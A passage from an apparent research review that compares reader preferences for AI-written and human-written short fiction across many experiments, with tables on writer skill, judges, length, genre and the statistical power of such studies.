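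Readers enjoyed GPT-4o's story more in 67% of 505 votes. The comparison is close to the test commenters on Lawrence's blog had asked for, since the human writers had won prizes at this length. But there were only ten pairs, and the team picked the human stories to range from less to more kitschy, so they may not represent the competition's best work. The reported margin of error, 63% to 71%, covers variation between votes but not between stories.

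Klinge and colleagues also asked which story was kitschier, and the answer depended on what readers meant by the word:

| What "kitsch" meant to the reader | Readers | Votes calling GPT-4o's story the kitschier one |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% |
| Badly written or in poor taste | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky, with a niche appeal | 27 | 42.2% |

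In every group, 60% to 72% of the votes for enjoyment still went to GPT-4o's story. Readers who took kitsch to mean easy reading liked GPT-4o's story even more when they also found it kitschier. Readers can therefore judge the same ten pairs of stories for or against the model, depending on the question and how they interpret it. Words such as "creative" and "well written" are just as open to interpretation, and most experiments don't ask readers how they understand them.

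The *New York Times* quiz also showed accomplished writing to general readers, and 54% of them preferred the AI's. According to *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, Claude picked the human passages and then wrote its own versions. The blogger chose the human passage three times out of five and thought some of the human samples weren't especially good. When a model selects the passages its writing is compared with, it may unintentionally select ones it can match.

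### The experiments side by side

The table lists the main contests, roughly from the least to the most practiced human writers. Years are those of publication.

| Study | Model | Length | Genre and language | Human writers | Judges | Instructions to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2024 | 60 models | About five sentences | Cue words, English | 60 online recruits | 96 lay readers, 2 psychology students | Same as the people's | Lay readers rated models higher, the students did not |
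| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-235B | 3–5 sentences | Cue words, English | About 200 online recruits | Lay readers | Cue words, no complex sentences | Model higher |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4 Turbo | Mostly 100–250 words | Open, English | Online recruits in teams of six | Lay readers | Six separate steps | Model 5.10, people 4.35 of 7 |
| Shiiku and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | Starts at about 50 words | Open, English | Online recruits | Lay readers | Elaborate on a story | Model 3.57, people 2.48 of 5 |
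| Appel and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-3.5 | Up to 400 words | Entertainment, German | 100 undergraduates | 380 lay readers | Zero-shot | Equal enjoyment, students more absorbing |
| Marco, Rello and Gonzalo, 2024 | BART-large | About 80 tokens | Film synopses, English | Writers for Wikipedia and film databases | 68 business students | Fine-tuned, title only | Model 2.11, people 1.85 of 4 |
| *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, 2026 | Five models from late 2025 | 200–500 words for the models | Forum premises, English and Italian | Reddit hobbyists | 115 volunteers | Zero-shot, as a creative writer | Models 3.27, people 3.16 of 5 |
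| Park, 2026 | Entrants' choice, 2024 | Not stated | Student contest, English | Students | 3 literature professors | Entrants' choice | Machine-only entries in the middle |
| Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023 | 12 models | 23–1,223 words | Comic epic, English | 5 creative writing students | 10 creative writing students | Zero-shot | GPT-4 80, students 70 of 100 |
| Chu and Liu, 2024 | GPT-4 | About 480–1,100 words | Persuasive stories, English | Authors of published research materials | Over 2,000 lay readers | Description of the original | People generally more absorbing |
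| Sears and Weisberg, 2026 | ChatGPT | Short stories | Matched themes, English | Authors of three stories | 1,682 lay readers | Matching theme or story | Model 6% higher for quality |
| Lawrence, 2023 | ChatGPT 4 | About 350 words | Fantasy, English | 4 published novelists | Blog readers | Theme and a hint | Novelists ahead |
| Lawrence, 2025 | ChatGPT 5 | About 350 words | Fantasy, English | 4 well-known novelists | Blog readers | Theme and a hint | Model ahead |
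| Klinge and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | About 500 words | Flash fiction, English | Competition winners | 101 lay readers | One-sentence premise | Model chosen 67% |
| *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, 2025 | Three models from 2024 | Up to 450 words | Literary imitation, English | 28 MFA-trained writers | 28 MFA-trained and 516 general readers | Description and 20 samples | Models chosen 27% and 57% for quality |
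| The same study, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | Up to 450 words | Literary imitation, English | The same writers | The same readers | Trained on the author's books | Model chosen 58% and 70% |
| Asano and Bastos, 2026 | ChatGPT-4 | Second halves of short excerpts | Three genres, Japanese | Professionals and amateurs | 58 readers with literary backgrounds | Zero-shot, detailed or edited | Authors' endings slightly ahead of zero-shot |
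| *New York Times* quiz, 2026 | Claude | Passages | Mixed, English | Published authors | Over 86,000 self-selected readers | Rework a passage it chose | Model chosen 54% |
| Haverals and Martin, 2025 | GPT-4 | Short passages | 30 styles, English | Queneau, in translation | 556 readers | Plain text and a style | Model chosen 55% unlabeled |
| Farrell, 2026 | ChatGPT-4o | 1,331–1,807 words | Literary, Italian | Alberto Moravia | 18 library readers | Plot of the original | Model ahead, within chance |
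| The Pron contest, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | About 600 words | Film synopses, Spanish and English | Patricio Pron | 6 literary experts | Zero-shot | Pron 1.94, model 0.94 and 0.76 of 3 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | About 1,400 words | Literary, English | *New Yorker* authors | 10 experts | One-sentence plot, then lengthening | People passed 85% of tests, best model 30% |

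The seven contests at the top all compared ordinary writers with a model, used stories of less than about 500 words and relied mainly on lay readers as judges. The two contests at the bottom, which had the largest human leads, used much better writers, expert judges and longer texts. Any of these three differences could explain the gap between the two groups' results.

The scoring method also varies between studies. Li and colleagues point out that the fourteen yes-or-no tests from the *New Yorker* experiment suit expert raters and professionally edited stories of roughly 1,000 words or more. Several of the tests depend on material that a very short story doesn't contain, so neither people nor models could score well on them at 60 words.

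The middle of the table is more useful for separating skill from expertise.

| Human writers | Lay judges | Expert judges |
|---|---|---|
| Students, hobbyists and recruits | AI ahead or level on most measures | Roughly level in two small contests |
| Published or prize-winning writers | AI ahead or level in most, novelists ahead in Lawrence's 2023 test | People far ahead in the Pron and *New Yorker* contests and against prompted models in English, nearly level in Japanese |

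Lay readers leaned toward the AI text or saw little difference, whether the human writers were weak or strong. So better human writers are not enough to give people a large lead. Expert judges favored people by a wider margin when the human writers were better, but there is little evidence on how experts compare amateurs with AI. It comes from ten creative writing students and three professors, and the professors read only four stories written by AI alone. The two psychology students who judged stories in Ismayilzada's study leaned toward those by people, but that does little to settle the question.

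### Comparisons that change one thing

Some experiments change one condition and keep nearly everything else constant. They provide better evidence about causes than any comparison between rows of the main table.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained or general readers | Passages and question | AI chosen 27% or 57% |
| The model | Comic prompt and judges | 32 to 80 points of 100 |
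| True or swapped author labels | Queneau's and GPT-4's passages | AI chosen 47.8% or 61.5% |
| GPT-4's titles or Pron's | GPT-4 and its judges | GPT-4's originality of style 57% higher with Pron's |
| Prompting or fine-tuning | GPT-4o and its trained readers | AI chosen 19% or 58% for quality |

The scores depended heavily on which model was tested. Alpaca scored lowest and GPT-4 highest, and both were available in April 2023. Two teams that each tested one model that month could have reached opposite conclusions about how AI compares with human writers.

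The effects of writer skill, length and language can be seen only by comparing different studies. Only Asano and Bastos had the same judges compare both amateurs and professionals with the same model, and their averages combine the two groups. None of the contests in the table asked the same writers and model for both short and long stories. The language test with Pron comes closer to a direct comparison, but a different panel judged GPT-4's English texts.

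The closest thing to a test of length is the translation experiment by Ferstler's team, in which the same readers judged whole 8,000-word openings and then short passages from them. They preferred the human translation 63% of the time for the whole openings and 68% for the passages, so the human lead did not grow with length. This may not hold for original stories, because a translator doesn't have to invent or control a plot.

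### What is known about genre

The contests in the table cover fantasy, literary fiction, comic epic, film synopses and flash fiction on mixed subjects. Crime, horror and children's fiction are nearly absent. The Czech entrants wrote horror and detective stories, but all of them used AI. Lawrence's fantasy readers preferred ChatGPT's stories in 2025, and the *New Yorker* judges preferred the magazine's. These results don't show that models are better at fantasy than at literary realism, because the writers, judges and story lengths also differed between genres.

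Genre can also differ within a contest if writers choose their own subjects. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, people wrote stories with different amounts of help from AI. The more creative work the AI did, the more often the stories were fantasy, crime or science fiction. Young adult fiction was most common in stories from the first day of the experiment. A reader who likes fantasy might prefer the AI-assisted stories for their genre, however well they are written.

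Of the studies from 2025 and 2026, Haverals and Martin's comes closest to varying genre with human judges. Their thirty styles include a science fiction version of Queneau's anecdote. Queneau's version has a Martian and invented alien words, while GPT-4's turns the bus into a shuttle and the overcoat into a space jacket. When the versions were unlabeled, 15 of 30 readers (50%) chose GPT-4's, compared with 55.3% across all the styles. With 30 readers, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so science fiction may be no different from the other styles. Readers were also choosing the version that better matched the style, which need not be the better story.

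Other studies address the question but don't answer it. Raffloer and Green's 2025 experiment covered romance and science fiction but had no literary fiction for comparison. Asano and Bastos used three genres but didn't publish the rankings for each. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) compared AI-generated fiction with published novels and found that the AI texts preserve the differences between genres. It measured how similar the texts were, not which ones readers preferred.

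Genre may also change how much an AI label matters. Messingschlager and Appel found a smaller penalty for science fiction in their two experiments. *Know Your Author*, by Michael Todasco and Joselyn Cesare, found no reliable penalty for two summer stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and recommends that future work vary genre, length and quality.

Such an experiment would need many stories. In the imitation study, the fine-tuned model's share of the quality choices had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across authors. If pairs of stories vary as much within a genre, the standard error of the difference between two genres, with *m* pairs in each, is 14 × √(2/*m*) points. Ten pairs per genre give a standard error of 6.3 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. With forty pairs per genre, it could detect differences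 of about 9 points. The human writers would also have to be equally good at each genre, which is hard to ensure even if all of them have won prizes.
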